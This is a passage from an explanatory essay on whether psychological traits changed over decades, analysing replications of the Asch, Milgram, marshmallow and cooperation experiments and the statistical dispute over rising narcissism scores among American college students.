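The largest reported error comes from 25 studies of 200 people, with an SD of 0.5 and the slowest trend. The real change over the whole period was 24 × 0.001 = 0.024 SDs, far too small for a literature of this size to detect. The paper's formula gives a true change of 0.0125. The estimate was 0.105, so the ratio of estimated to true change is 8.4. The ratio falls to 4.4 when the true change is expressed in the right units, as 0.024 SDs.

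Chance can explain the rest. In SDs, the average of 200 people has a standard error of 1/√200, or about 0.071. For 25 consecutive years, the squared distances from the middle year add up to 1,300. The standard error of the estimated change is therefore

24 × 0.071 / √1,300 ≈ 0.047

The estimate differed from the true value by 0.081, or about 1.7 standard errors. An error at least that large occurs about 9 percent of the time. Dividing by a true value close to zero makes an ordinary error look very large, and another random draw could easily have produced a negative ratio.

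The published table also suggests that the simulation used very few random draws. For 25 studies of 200 people, the estimates are identical to three decimal places for every population SD, and all 33 are too high, by 0.05 to 0.08 SDs. This would happen if Rudolph and colleagues had drawn one set of samples and reused it. Simulations of bias normally repeat each condition thousands of times and average the results, because an error in a single draw could come from either bias or chance.

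In the right units, all 132 estimates fall within about 0.08 SDs of the true change. Anyone can repeat these calculations from the paper's formulas and table, and Rudolph and colleagues published their code. Their simulation gives no evidence that d is systematically wrong, and it gives mild evidence that d works when the trend is steady and the samples are comparable.

### Which objections survive

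The objections about period and cohort effects and about treating "college students" as a single age both survive, since neither depended on the simulation.

Dividing by the SD of individuals solves the problem of ecological correlations because averaging leaves the slope unchanged. This answers a third objection, from Rudolph and colleagues, who wrote that they knew of no mathematical reason why the division should solve the problem. Their own table illustrates that the slope stays the same.

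Twenge conceded in 2004 that the technique probably still gives somewhat higher effect sizes. This is true in a limited sense, because the average SD within samples leaves out differences between colleges. If colleges differ by 0.14 SDs, as in the earlier 25-sample example, including those differences would lower d by only about 1 percent. In Wang and Luan's perfectionism data, where studies varied much more, including them would lower d from 0.55 to about 0.49.

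The simulation also left out most of the complications of real literatures. Rudolph and colleagues drew every sample at random from the same population and included exactly one study per year. They used one study per year to avoid dependence between samples from the same year, which they said earlier analyses had overlooked, so they couldn't measure how much that dependence matters.

Differences between colleges affect the precision of d more than its size. With 25 yearly samples of 200 people, differences of 0.14 SDs raise the standard error of the estimated change from 0.047 to about 0.10. A true rise of 0.33 SDs, which Twenge and colleagues reported in 2008 for narcissism, would then typically have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.53. This interval is valid only if the mix of colleges didn't drift over the years.

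## The Asch experiment repeated from the 1950s to the 1990s and since

Unlike questionnaires, which depend on how people describe themselves, the Asch experiment records how people act when a group contradicts them. Psychologists have repeated it often enough since the early 1950s to look for a trend. The best estimate is that conformity in American experiments fell by about a third of a standard deviation over forty years. That estimate depends heavily on how the analysis adjusts for differences between the experiments, and newer experiments in other countries don't clearly show a further fall.

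### What participants went through

Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, describes the procedure that later experimenters copied or altered. The participant arrived to find other students who seemed to be waiting for the same vision experiment but were actors. They left the second-to-last seat free, so the participant would hear nearly everyone else answer first.

The actors answered correctly in the first two of the 18 rounds, to win some trust, and in four later ones. In the other 12, they chose a line that was between 0.75 and 1.75 inches too long or too short. They were told not to look at the participant or pretend to be surprised if the participant answered differently. The experimenter wrote down every answer without comment.

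The participants, all white male students, answered incorrectly in 36.8 percent of the rounds in which the majority gave a wrong answer, compared with 0.7 percent for 37 control students who wrote down their answers individually. When the actors answered correctly, the participants made 3 errors in 738 judgments.

A quarter of the 123 participants never went along with the group, and 35 made eight or more errors, including 6 who went along all 12 times. Asch's table of scores implies an SD of 3.8 errors out of 12, or 32 percentage points.

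The error rate also varied with the lines, from 17 percent in the first round with a wrong majority to 54 percent in the fourth, so dropping a few rounds or drawing new lines could change the overall rate. Rates at Asch's three colleges were 33, 43 and 39 percent, but chance could explain the differences.

### Explanations after the fact

In the 1970s and 1980s, psychologists began to compare new results with Asch's and to attribute the differences to politics. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) reviews these attempts. Knud Larsen ran the experiment three times in the United States. In 1974 Larsen reported less conformity than Asch had found, and attributed this to the questioning attitude of students in the Vietnam era. In 1979 the rate was higher, which Larsen explained by fading activism and a stronger interest in careers. *The Asch Conformity Experiment* (Larsen, 1990) covers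 a third round from 1988, when conformity had fallen somewhat again, possibly because protest had revived.

Several writers, including Larsen, suggested that the high conformity rate Asch found partly reflected the McCarthy era, the years around 1950 when American politicians hunted for communists and dissent was risky. The British psychologists Perrin and Spencer similarly called Asch's result a "child of its time" after finding almost no conformity among British students, according to Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*. They thought universities had come to value individuality and questioning the status quo. But they also found much more conformity among unemployed West Indians in Britain, so the date alone can't explain their results.

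A few years later, Nicholson, Cole and Rocklin found a low level of conformity among British students. They suggested that the Falklands War might have drawn the country together since Perrin and Spencer's experiment. Lalancette and Standing found no conformity among Canadian students in 1990, although they used a variant of the procedure.

Other experiments from the same period suggested the opposite. Researchers in Britain, Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal reported rates comparable to Asch's between 1981 and 1995. In *Conformity in the Asch experiment*, Lamb and Alsikafi (1980) predicted that conformity would be higher than in earlier studies, and found that it was. Their prediction drew on a theory that modern industrial societies produce more "other-directed" people, who take their cues from their peers.

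A researcher can find a political event to fit a rise or a fall in conformity because there are so many to choose from. None of these experiments measured the activism or national unity that was supposed to explain its result. Many of the differences may be sampling error. With an SD of 32 percentage points, an experiment on 40 people has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and Bond and Smith give the same margin for one of Asch's early experiments. Larsen's 1979 experiment also differed from Asch's in the size of the majority and the gender of the participants.

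### Pooling 133 experiments

Bond and Smith searched for experiments up to 1994 in which one adult judged Asch-type lines while facing a unanimous majority of at least two people. They found 68 reports of 133 experiments, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. Ninety-seven of the experiments took place in the United States. In 94 experiments, participants sat with actors, as in Asch's version. In the other 39, they sat in separate booths and received false information about how the others had answered, a method that Richard Crutchfield introduced in 1955.

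Bond and Smith calculated the effect of group pressure as

d = (average errors under pressure − average errors alone) / SD of errors under pressure

The usual formula pools the standard deviations of both groups. That makes little sense here, because people judging alone make almost no errors, so their scores hardly vary. For Asch's data the formula gives (4.41 − 0.08) / 3.84, or about 1.13.

This measure, d, could stay almost the same even if conformity weakened uniformly over time. If each of Asch's participants had made half as many errors, the error rate would have dropped from 37 to 18 percent, but the SD would also have halved, leaving d at about 1.10. The problem is smaller for the 33 studies that gave no usable SD. Bond and Smith estimated those SDs from the number of rounds with a wrong majority, so d does follow the error rate there.

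The average d was 0.92, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.89 to 0.96. Participants made errors in 29 percent of the relevant rounds on average, and the averages for individual experiments ranged from 0 to 60 percent. Experiments that used actors and exactly Asch's 1956 lines averaged 25 percent. That average is well below Asch's own 37 percent, but it isn't by itself evidence of a decline, because it combines early and late experiments. Asch's groups may have conformed more than most groups did in the 1950s.

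Heterogeneity was large, with about 71 percent of the variation between the experiments' results due to something other than sampling error (I²). Bond and Smith had to remove 38 of the 133 experiments before the remaining results were consistent with a single effect size.

### The American trend

To estimate the trend, Bond and Smith used only the 97 American experiments, because the political changes that might affect conformity in the United States may not have happened elsewhere. They regressed d on the year of the experiment, first as the only predictor and then with seven other features.

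| Regression | Change in d per year | Over 40 years | Approximate change in the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year alone | −0.004 (not significant) | −0.16 | −5 percentage points |
| Other features held constant | −0.008 (p < 0.01) | −0.32 | −10 percentage points |

The last column assumes that the standard deviation stayed at Asch's 32 points. A 10-point fall would have taken Asch's error rate from 37 to 27 percent.

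The slope doubles because American experiments changed in ways that hid part of the decline. Later experiments tested more women, who conformed more than men, with an average d of 1.04 against 0.85. They also tended to use wrong lines closer to the right length, and people conform more when the correct answer is less obvious. Going by the correlations Bond and Smith published, the rising share of women accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap between the two slopes and the more ambiguous lines for about a third, while the remaining features slightly offset them.

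Those remaining features include the size of the majority and whether its members belonged to the participant's own group. Both affect conformity; a majority of outsiders, for example, lowered d by about 0.21. But neither changed much over the years, so holding them constant makes little difference to the trend.

The adjusted slope better shows whether similar people in a similar experiment conformed less in later decades. The adjustment for women has good support. In 17 experiments that tested both sexes under the same conditions, women again conformed more, and the gap showed no sign of narrowing over time. The adjustment for ambiguous lines has weaker support, because ambiguity didn't significantly predict conformity when Bond and Smith analyzed all the countries together.

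The controls change the size and statistical significance of the American trend but not its direction. Even the adjusted result is less certain than its p-value implies. The eight features together explained only about 18 percent of the variation among the American experiments, and the remaining variation was about twice what chance would produce. Bond and Smith calculated their p-values as if the remaining variation were due to chance alone. A common correction, which widens the standard errors to match the remaining variation, would raise the p-value for the trend from below 0.01 to between 0.02 and 0.08.

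Another result favors a real decline. Bond and Smith also analyzed the 50 experiments from all countries that used Asch's 1956 lines, with or without small changes, and had the necessary data on cultural values. After they removed four outliers, their model fitted well and the decline was steep, with a standardized slope of −0.44 compared with −0.19 in the American analysis. If the decline came only from researchers' departures from Asch's materials, it should have been weaker in this group. This finding warrants some caution because they removed the outliers after seeing the results.

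The shape of the trend is less clear. Larsen had proposed that conformity fell in the late 1960s and early 1970s and then recovered. Bond and Smith tested this by adding a squared term for the year, which allows for a curved trend. The term wasn't significant and barely improved the fit. However, the median publication year of the 133 experiments was 1968, so there is much less evidence from the later decades, when the recovery should have appeared, than from the 1950s and 1960s.

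The same shortage affects the McCarthy-era explanation. If fear of political accusations had raised the conformity rate Asch found, conformity should have dropped soon after the mid-1950s and then leveled off. A steady decline fits the data about as well as that pattern does, which is weak evidence against the explanation.

### Did participants learn the trick?

Bond and Smith could not control for participants' suspicion, which they thought might explain some of the wide variation between experiments. If more students recognized the trick as Asch's work became famous, conformity could have declined in the laboratory but not elsewhere.

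Lamb and Alsikafi expected participants who knew about the Asch experiment to conform more, but their results didn't support this. They proposed a "defiant subject effect" as a possible reason, and thought it might also partly explain Larsen's low conformity rate in 1974.

More recent evidence suggests suspicion is a smaller problem, at least outside psychology classes. After running the experiment on the University of Bern campus, Franzen and Mader asked 210 people what they thought it was about. Only three named Asch's experiment or suspected that others in the room were actors. Another 24 guessed that it concerned group pressure or conformity, and leaving them out didn't substantially change the results. People may not admit their suspicions, and students in the 1970s may have been warier, so this doesn't settle what happened in the American experiments.

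### Individualism as a cause

The popular explanation for the decline in conformity is that Americans became more individualistic. According to The Society Pages, Jean Twenge includes the later history of the Asch experiment in her evidence that they did. The two arguments support each other only if somebody measures individualism separately, and Bond and Smith's American analysis does not measure it.

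They did compare countries, using scores for individualism, meaning the priority people give to personal goals over those of their group, from three international surveys. The best known is Geert Hofstede's survey of employees of a multinational company. With the other features held constant, each additional point on Hofstede's scale was associated with a d about 0.007 lower. A gap of 50 points between two countries would predict a difference of 0.35, slightly more than the adjusted American decline over forty years. The other two surveys also linked individualism to lower conformity, and cultural values were the strongest predictor in each analysis.

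This makes individualism a plausible cause of the American decline but doesn't show that it was the cause. Each country received one score for the whole period, so the analysis can't show whether or when American values changed. Countries that differ in individualism also differ in wealth, schooling and much else. The comparison also rests on little data, since ten of the 17 countries contributed only one experiment. Bond and Smith call rising individualism only one possible explanation of the decline. Most of the experiments tested students, so they can't separate cohort effects from period effects.

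The experiment may also measure different things in different places. Bond and Smith point out that where people value harmony highly, agreeing in public while disagreeing in private may count as tact. The same could apply to different decades in one country. Fewer errors might mean that students had become more independent, or that they no longer thought it rude to contradict a roomful of strangers.

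### Experiments since 2000

If the adjusted American slope had continued and applied elsewhere, conformity would have fallen by more than half a standard deviation between Asch's experiments and 2021, and the error rate would now be about 20 percent. With the unadjusted slope, it would be about 28 percent.

Franzen and Mader's 33 percent error rate comes from participants in Bern in 2021 who, like Asch's, received no reward for accuracy. When each correct answer earned one Swiss franc, the rate was 25 percent. Franzen and Mader also summarize two other recent replications with actors, one by Takano and Sogon with male students in Japan and one by Ušto and colleagues with students of both sexes in Bosnia and Herzegovina. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the Bosnian experiment as a success.

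| Experiment | Participants under pressure | Actors per group | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asch | 123 American men | about 8 | 36.8% |
| Takano and Sogon | 40 Japanese men | 6 to 9 | 25% |
| Ušto and colleagues | 95 Bosnian men and women | 5 | 35.4% |
| Franzen and Mader, accuracy unpaid | 99 people in Bern | 5 | 33% |
| Franzen and Mader, accuracy paid | 103 people in Bern | 5 | 25% |

These rates are at or above the 25 percent average of the strict replications that Bond and Smith found, so they don't look like a continued decline. The newest experiments give little support to the premise of a question in *Conformity*, an open textbook chapter by Adetula, Adetula and colleagues, which asks readers why people in more recent studies are less likely to conform.

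These results don't rule out a moderate decline either. Franzen and Mader call their result a perfect replication, based on a test that compares their six rounds with Asch's twelve. Comparing participants rather than rounds is more informative. If participants in Bern varied as much as Asch's did, the difference between the two rates is 4 percentage points, plus or minus about 8, so the rate could have fallen by as much as 12 points.

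The sample and the lines used in Bern may also have raised the error rate. Women made up 61 percent of the sample, which by Bond and Smith's estimate would add about 4 percentage points compared with an all-male sample. Some of the lines were harder to tell apart, and errors ranged from 10 percent in one round to 47 percent in another. With Asch's lines and only men, the error rate might have been well below 33 percent.

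Franzen and Mader also had the actors give uniform answers to five political questions. On average, the share of participants who said "yes" was 38 percentage points higher when the group said "yes" than when it said "no". In Crutchfield's work from the 1950s, 58 percent of people under group pressure agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 19 percent of people who answered alone. The gaps are almost identical, but Crutchfield's reflects group pressure in only one direction, while the Swiss gap combines pressure toward "yes" and toward "no". If anything, this suggests that the group had less influence in Bern, though the questions were too different for a firm comparison.

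The psychologists Kazuo Mori and Miho Arai ran the experiment without actors, whose performances may be unconvincing. According to the British Psychological Society, they tested 104 people in groups of four, all wearing filter glasses. Three people in each group wore identical glasses, while the fourth wore a different pair and saw another line as the match, so the majority gave its "wrong" answer sincerely.

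Among participants in the minority, only the women conformed. In a comment on the Association for Psychological Science's *Asch Lives On* (2011), the researchers added that people conformed as often when the majority was split as when it was unanimous. This contradicts Asch, who found that one truthful partner cut errors by three quarters. But only 16 women and 10 men were in the minority, too few men to show that Japanese men had stopped conforming. Takano and Sogon's 40 men, who faced actors, gave wrong answers a quarter of the time.

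None of these experiments took place in the United States, where Bond and Smith found the decline. *Asch Lives On* presents an American video demonstration by Anthony Pratkanis in which people still give in to the group, but a demonstration can't provide a rate to compare with Asch's. To find out whether the American decline continued after the early 1990s, researchers would need to repeat Asch's 18 rounds at several American colleges, with enough men to match the original sample and a control group that judges the lines without group pressure.

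## Other experiments repeated over decades: obedience, waiting and cooperation

Conformity may have fallen in American laboratories, but other experiments repeated over decades show different trends. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people obeyed about as often in the 1970s as in the early 1960s. Children in the 2000s waited longer for a treat than children in the 1960s, and strangers in the United States cooperated slightly more in the 2010s than in the 1950s.

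Like the Asch experiment, these tasks measure behavior directly, but their results depend on the procedure, and researchers changed parts of it over the years.

### Obedience

In 1961 and 1962, Milgram told participants they were helping with a study of learning. Whenever a "learner" made a mistake, the participant had to give a stronger electric shock, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. If the participant hesitated, the experimenter told them to continue. In three versions, 65 percent of participants went to 450 volts.

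Blass (1999), in *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years*, looked for a trend over time in 20 obedience results published between 1963 and 1985. Six came from Milgram and 14 from researchers who repeated his standard procedure, in which the participant can't see the learner. Obedience ranged from 28 to 91 percent. Blass ranked the results by year and by obedience rate, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.002. Adding four results from a version with the learner close by changed the correlation to −0.008.

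The paper lists every result, so readers can repeat the calculation. The 14 American results alone give a correlation of about 0.03. But 20 results are too few to rule out a moderate trend, since a true correlation of about 0.4 in either direction could go undetected by chance. The adjusted decline in the American Asch experiments was only about half that strong.

The experiments also differed in ways that could mask a change. The last American result dates from 1976, and the three later ones come from Jordan and Austria. One Jordanian experiment tested children aged 6 to 16, and the Austrian one replaced the shocks with ultrasound waves that supposedly damaged the skin. Blass didn't adjust for these differences or give larger experiments more weight.

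By then, American psychologists could mostly no longer run the full experiment. Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram's Experiment Today?* attributes this to the American Psychological Association's ethical principles of 1973 and the National Research Act of 1974, which effectively ruled out experiments likely to cause participants serious distress.

In 2009, Jerry Burger published an experiment that partly got around the rules. He stopped each session once it was clear whether the participant would continue past 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. In the comparable Milgram experiment, 33 of 40 people (82.5 percent) had continued past that point, and 26 of those 33 had gone on to 450 volts. In Burger's experiment, 28 of 40 people (70 percent) were willing to continue. If the same share of those 28 had gone on to 450 volts, full obedience would have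 been about 55 percent, compared with 65 percent in Milgram's experiment.

With 40 people in each group, the 12.5-point difference has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the data fit anything from a small rise in obedience to a fall of 31 points. Burger also screened out people who knew about Milgram's work or seemed likely to find the experiment too stressful. He repeatedly told participants that they could leave and keep their payment, which probably made disobedience easier. But his sample included many more Asian Americans than Milgram's, which may have hidden part of a decline.

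### Does knowing the experiment change the result?

Gergen argued in 1973 that people who learn about a psychological finding can stop behaving as it predicts. If so, obedience should have fallen as Milgram's experiment became famous. Blass takes the flat trend as indirect evidence against this idea. The evidence is weak because the estimate of the trend is imprecise and Blass couldn't tell how many participants in the later experiments had heard of Milgram.

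Blass also describes two unpublished attempts to test the idea directly. In 1978, Brant ran a similar experiment with 44 students whose courses had covered the obedience research, and only four refused to take part. But Brant never checked whether the students had done the reading or attended the lectures, and they could choose any shock level.

In 1982, Shelton had participants read a detailed summary of Milgram's experiment and answer questions about it. They then played the experimenter in a similar study and supervised a "teacher" who gave the shocks. They knew that the learner was an actor, but not that the teacher was one too. The teacher grew anxious and angry and pleaded with them to stop, yet 22 of 24 participants kept ordering the teacher to continue, up to 450 volts.

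Shelton's result shows that people can understand Milgram's experiment and still fail to recognize their own situation as a version of it, but not that they would obey in the original experiment. A student who recognizes the shock generator knows that nobody is getting hurt, and so has no moral reason to stop. Familiarity could therefore raise the obedience rate as well as lower it, which is a good reason to exclude people who know the experiment, as Burger did.

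### Waiting for a second treat

In the marshmallow test, a child can have one treat right away or two if they wait until the experimenter returns. Preschoolers are unlikely to have heard of the test, so prior knowledge is less of a problem than in experiments with adults.

*Kids These Days!* (Protzko, 2020) examined fifty years of marshmallow test results. A 2017 preprint of the paper covers more than 30 trials conducted between 1968 and 2017. According to *Still Misunderstanding The Marshmallow Test* (Mike the Mad Biologist, 2017), the preprint found that waiting times, adjusted for age, rose by six seconds per year. That is one minute, or a fifth of an SD, per decade. Over fifty years the rise is about one SD, as large as the rise in anxiety that Twenge found with questionnaires.

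The British Psychological Society reports that the spread of waiting times stayed about the same, which suggests that impatient children improved along with patient ones. Protzko included unpublished studies, so selective publication is less likely to explain the improvement.

In *Cohort Effects in Children's Delay of Gratification* (2018), Stephanie Carlson and colleagues made a simpler comparison, between the original children from Stanford's preschool in the 1960s and two later groups. According to Pinker's *Kids Today Are Actually More Patient Than Kids 50 Years Ago*, these were 135 children at Columbia University's Toddler Center in the 1980s and 540 children at preschools associated with the universities of Washington and Minnesota in the 2000s. The average wait rose from about five minutes to six and then seven.

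Both analyses found a rise, but the one Carlson's team found was about three seconds per year, half of Protzko's estimate. One possible reason is that the team compared waits within a ten-minute period (Medical Xpress, 2018). A child who would have waited 15 minutes counts the same as one who would have given up just after ten, so the limit hides any improvement beyond ten minutes.

The choice between one treat now and two later stayed the same, but the value of the treats may have changed. Letting children choose treats they liked partly addresses this, though a child who gets sweets every day may still find one marshmallow less tempting. That would make waiting easier, but it would also make a second marshmallow less worth waiting for. Children may also have become more used to waiting, or more confident that an unfamiliar adult would come back with the treat. Either change could lead them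 to wait longer without quite being an improvement in self-control.

The samples are a bigger weakness. Carlson's three groups came from different university preschools, which may explain part of the rise. Protzko's larger collection depends less on any one preschool. If later researchers recruited more children from outside academic families, the pooled data would understate the rise, because academics' children probably wait longer than average.

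### Why adults expected the opposite

Before analyzing the data, Protzko asked 260 experts in cognitive development what they expected. Just over half predicted that children had become worse at waiting, 32 percent predicted no change and 16 percent predicted an improvement. Many blamed phones, tablets and computers, according to Reason's *Gen Z and Millennials Are Better Than Their Parents at Delaying Gratification*. Carlson and colleagues surveyed 354 American adults, who also expected today's children to be less patient.

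In *Who Denigrates Today's Youth?*, Protzko and Schooler (2022) attribute such beliefs to a memory bias. Adults don't remember well what children used to be like, so they fill the gap with what they themselves are like now. In their earlier research, well-read adults were especially likely to think that children enjoy reading less than they used to, and adults who respect authority were especially likely to think that children respect it less. A real decline can't easily explain this pattern, because all the adults were judging the same generation of children.

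In a new survey of 1,264 American adults, older people judged today's children more harshly on all ten traits, although the difference for intelligence could be due to chance. People 40 years older rated children's ability to wait for a reward about 0.7 points lower on a seven-point scale. This age difference alone doesn't prove bias, because the survey asked people to compare today's children with those of their own childhood, so a 70-year-old was judging change over a much longer period than a 30-year-old. If children had really declined, older people should have reported a larger decline. But the experiments found that children had become better at waiting.

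The survey also used items from the NPI to test whether the bias extends to bad traits. People who scored as less entitled were slightly more likely to think that children are becoming more entitled. This result is uncertain because the authors may have mixed up the entitlement and self-sufficiency scales. The paper's table lists "I rarely depend on anyone else to get things done" under entitlement, but it reads like an item about self-sufficiency.

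### Cooperation between strangers

In a social dilemma, each person does best by being selfish, but everyone does better if all cooperate. Suppose four strangers get $10 each and can put any amount into a shared pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Each person gets back only 50 cents of every dollar they contribute, but if all four contribute everything, each ends up with $20. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people face the same kind of conflict. According to *The Cooperation Databank*, researchers have used standardized versions of these tasks since the mid-1950s.

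*Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* (Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues, 2022) pooled 511 American studies from 1956 to 2017, with 660 samples and 63,342 participants. The researchers measured cooperation as the share of choices that were cooperative or the share of money that people contributed. Cooperation rose from 0.38 to 0.46 after allowing for differences in procedure, according to Discover's *Study Shows Cooperation Among Strangers Is Increasing*.

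The model behind these figures uses the log-odds of cooperation, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the cooperation rate. The estimated log-odds rose by 0.005 per year, or about 0.31 over 61 years. A rate of 0.38 has log-odds of −0.49, and adding 0.31 gives −0.18, or a rate of about 0.45. This matches the published figure after rounding.

The rise is small compared with the differences between experiments. The *Supplementary Materials for Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* show that the year alone explained about 2 percent of the variation in results. The true log-odds of cooperation varied around the trend line with a standard deviation of about 0.65, which is more than the line rises in six decades.

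It is also unclear whether cooperation was still rising at the end of the period studied. In one analysis that allowed the trend to bend, cooperation rose between 1968 and 1999 and showed no clear change from then until 2013. A more flexible version found no clear change in any period. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the data don't support a curved trend.

The researchers recorded how the procedure changed, which makes it possible to estimate how much those changes matter:

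| Feature of the experiment | Correlation with year | Association with cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants could communicate | −0.12 | Higher |
| Participants could reward or punish each other | 0.15 | Higher |
| Payoffs were more favorable to cooperation | −0.15 | Higher |
| The same people played several rounds | −0.25 | Slightly lower, but uncertain |

Less communication and less favorable payoffs would have hidden part of a rise, while more rewards and punishments would have exaggerated it. These influences nearly cancel out, and the unadjusted slope was 0.006.

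Payment made no clear difference either. People playing for money cooperated about as much as people playing for imaginary rewards, and the trend remained when the analysis included the form of payment. However, the analysis did not record how much money people received or whether they had learned about social dilemmas in class. Yuan, Wu and colleagues suggest in *Changes in Cooperation Among Strangers in Chinese Society* (2023) that textbooks on the benefits of helping others may make students more cooperative.

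The Chinese study found a larger rise, from 0.33 in 1999 to 0.45 in 2019 after adjustment. It describes the trends in China and the United States as similar. This is true over each country's full period, but the evidence for an American rise is weakest in the years that overlap with the Chinese data.

### Looking for social causes

Yuan and colleagues compared cooperation among Americans with social conditions five and ten years earlier. Cooperation was higher after increases in income inequality, national wealth, urbanization and the share of people living alone. They treat these as possible causes, but all four rose steadily (their correlations with the year were 0.95 to 0.98), so the evidence is weak for the same reason as the evidence for Twenge's explanation of rising anxiety.

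In a better test, reported in the supplement, the researchers removed the long-term trend from each series and checked whether cooperation was unusually high when, for example, inequality was unusually high. None of the ten social indicators showed a clear link to cooperation, either in this test or in a comparison of year-to-year changes.

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the indicators could predict later cooperation. With the long-term trends removed, four of 90 tests were significant at the 0.05 level, about as many as chance would produce. The researchers point out that these analyses reduce 660 results to 62 yearly averages and don't account for differences in procedure, so the tests could miss a real cause. Still, the original correlations give little reason to prefer one explanation over another.

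People's beliefs about cooperation differed from the experimental record, as did their beliefs about children's patience. In *The belief in a decline in cooperation in the USA and China*, Liu, Spadaro and colleagues (2026) asked people to estimate how others would behave in a prisoner's dilemma at different times between 1960 and 2030. According to Human Progress, the 628 Americans and 449 Chinese surveyed believed that cooperation was declining.

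### Changed people or changed procedure

The cooperation experiments make it easiest to distinguish changes in behavior over time from the effects of changes in procedure. Researchers used many versions of the task in the same years, so an analyst can estimate the effect of communication or punishment separately from the effect of time. An analyst can't do the same for the effect of ethics rules in Milgram's experiment, because American researchers no longer ran the full version after the 1970s.

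Burger and Carlson dealt with differences in procedure by using the same cutoff for old and new sessions, 150 volts for Burger and ten minutes for Carlson. This makes the scores comparable, but it can't correct for differences in who took part. Researchers can't go back and apply Burger's screening to Milgram's participants, or test children from the same Stanford preschool in a decade when children were tested elsewhere.

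The size of a trend also affects which explanations are plausible. Even with good controls for the written rules, a modest change in how students understand the game could produce the whole rise in cooperation. The rise in waiting times that Protzko found is much larger, so a small change in procedure is less likely to explain it. The 12.5-point gap in obedience between Milgram and Burger is small enough that chance, the new safeguards or a real change in people could explain it.

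## The dispute over rising narcissism scores

In the best-known dispute about these trends, psychologists have argued since 2008 about why college students' scores on the 40-point Narcissistic Personality Inventory (NPI) rose by about two points. A change that small could come from a change in the students themselves or in the mix of colleges sampled.

### The rise and the first counterexample

In 2008, Jean Twenge and four colleagues pooled average scores on the Narcissistic Personality Inventory from 85 samples of American college students, a total of 16,475 people tested between 1982 and 2006. Scores rose by 0.33 standard deviations. The average student chose the narcissistic statement for 38 percent of the items in 1982 and for 43 percent in 2006. The researchers had data only on American undergraduates, so narcissism might have risen among people of all ages, as the British Psychological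 Society pointed out.

Kali Trzesniewski, Brent Donnellan and Richard Robins looked for the same rise at the University of California and didn't find it. Their sample had more than 25,000 students (Association for Psychological Science, *Do Today’s Young People Really Think They Are So Extraordinary?*), and scores had stayed about the same for 25 years (Elias, 2008, *Arrogance not rampant among the young, studies say*). Students at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in the early 1980s chose the narcissistic statement for 39 percent of the items, compared with 38 percent for students at Davis in 2006.

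The sample is too large for sampling error to explain the missing rise, but nearly all the students took the test at Davis after 2001. Twenge and Joshua Foster replied that the campus sampled had changed along with the year. If Davis students always score lower than Berkeley students, a real rise would not show up in the comparison. They added that the ethnic mix at Davis was changing, which could also hold the average down.

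They then looked at Davis alone and found that scores rose between 2002 and 2007. In The Jury Expert's *Narcissism in Gen Y* (2009), which presented both sides of the dispute, Twenge and Keith Campbell wrote that this rise was at least as fast as the national one. At the national rate, scores would rise only about half a point in five years. But Davis tested more than 3,000 students a year, so the difference between the 2002 and 2007 averages has a standard error of about 0.17 points, and chance would rarely produce a half-point rise. The Davis data can't show what happened before 2002.

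### The ethnic mix at Davis

The ethnic part of the reply is easy to check. When a group's share of the sample changes, the average moves by

change in share × difference between that group and everyone else

Twenge and Foster found that Asian American students scored 0.30 SD lower than white students. If the Asian share of a sample rose by 20 percentage points, the average would fall by 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 SD, or about 0.4 points on the NPI. *The Narcissism Epidemic Is Dead; Long Live the Narcissism Epidemic* (Wetzel, Brown and colleagues, 2017) reports that the Asian share at Davis rose from 37 percent in 2002 to 44 percent in 2008. That increase would lower the average by only 0.02 SD. To hide a rise of 0.33 SD, the share would have to grow by 110 percentage points, which is impossible.

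This calculation treats all other students as if they scored like white students. African American students tend to score higher, and their share fell from 7 percent of the Berkeley sample in 1992 to 2 percent of the Davis samples. Even if they scored half an SD above everyone else, that drop would lower the average by less than 0.03 SD. The Asian share was higher at Berkeley in the 1990s (42 and 45 percent) than at Davis in 2002, so that difference would have slightly raised the average.

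Groups can also follow different trends. Wetzel and colleagues found that scores fell by 0.36 SD among non-Asian students and by 0.10 SD among Asian students between the 1990s and the 2010s. Pooling the two groups therefore made the decline look smaller, which is the opposite of what Twenge and Foster suspected. But the 1990s students came from Berkeley and the later ones from Davis and Illinois, so campus and year changed together here too.

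### The campus itself

The reply's argument about campuses is much stronger. Wetzel and colleagues found that Davis students scored 0.29 SD lower than students at the University of Illinois. If all the early students came from colleges like Illinois and all the late ones came from Davis, the formula would give a fall of 1.00 × 0.29 = 0.29 SD, nearly enough to cancel the whole rise Twenge had reported.

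Other data suggest a similar gap between Davis and other campuses. Davis students averaged 14.75 points between 2002 and 2015. Students at the University of South Alabama averaged 16.02 over a somewhat longer period, and Twenge and colleagues calculated an average of 16.55 for samples from other American colleges.

The California comparison, however, depends on how much Davis students differ from Berkeley and Santa Cruz students in the same year. If Berkeley and Santa Cruz students score like Illinois students, scores rose by more than a quarter of an SD despite the equal averages, but if they score like Davis students, there was almost no rise. The campus objection therefore rules out California as a counterexample, but it does not show that Twenge's original estimate was right.

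### When one campus supplies most of the people

In 2010, Brent Roberts, Grant Edmonds and Emily Grijalva added the California data to Twenge's pooled samples, and the upward trend disappeared. In their table of yearly averages, adding the new students lowered the 2004 average from 18.22 points to 15.48. This drop of 2.74 points is larger than the entire rise of about 2.3 points from 1982 to 2006.

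Davis supplied 4,766 students aged 18 to 24 in 2004. If they averaged 15.2 points, as Davis students did in 2006, they must have made up about nine tenths of the combined 2004 sample. An average weighted by sample size therefore mostly reflects the scores of Davis students.

An example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose the 2004 data included 4,800 Davis students averaging 15.2 and three samples of 160 students from other colleges, each averaging 18.22. The random-effects weights in the last row are calculated by assuming that colleges' true averages have an SD of 1.5 points.

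| Way of combining the samples | Weight of Davis | Average for 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave Davis out | 0% | 18.2 |
| Weight by number of people | 91% | 15.5 |
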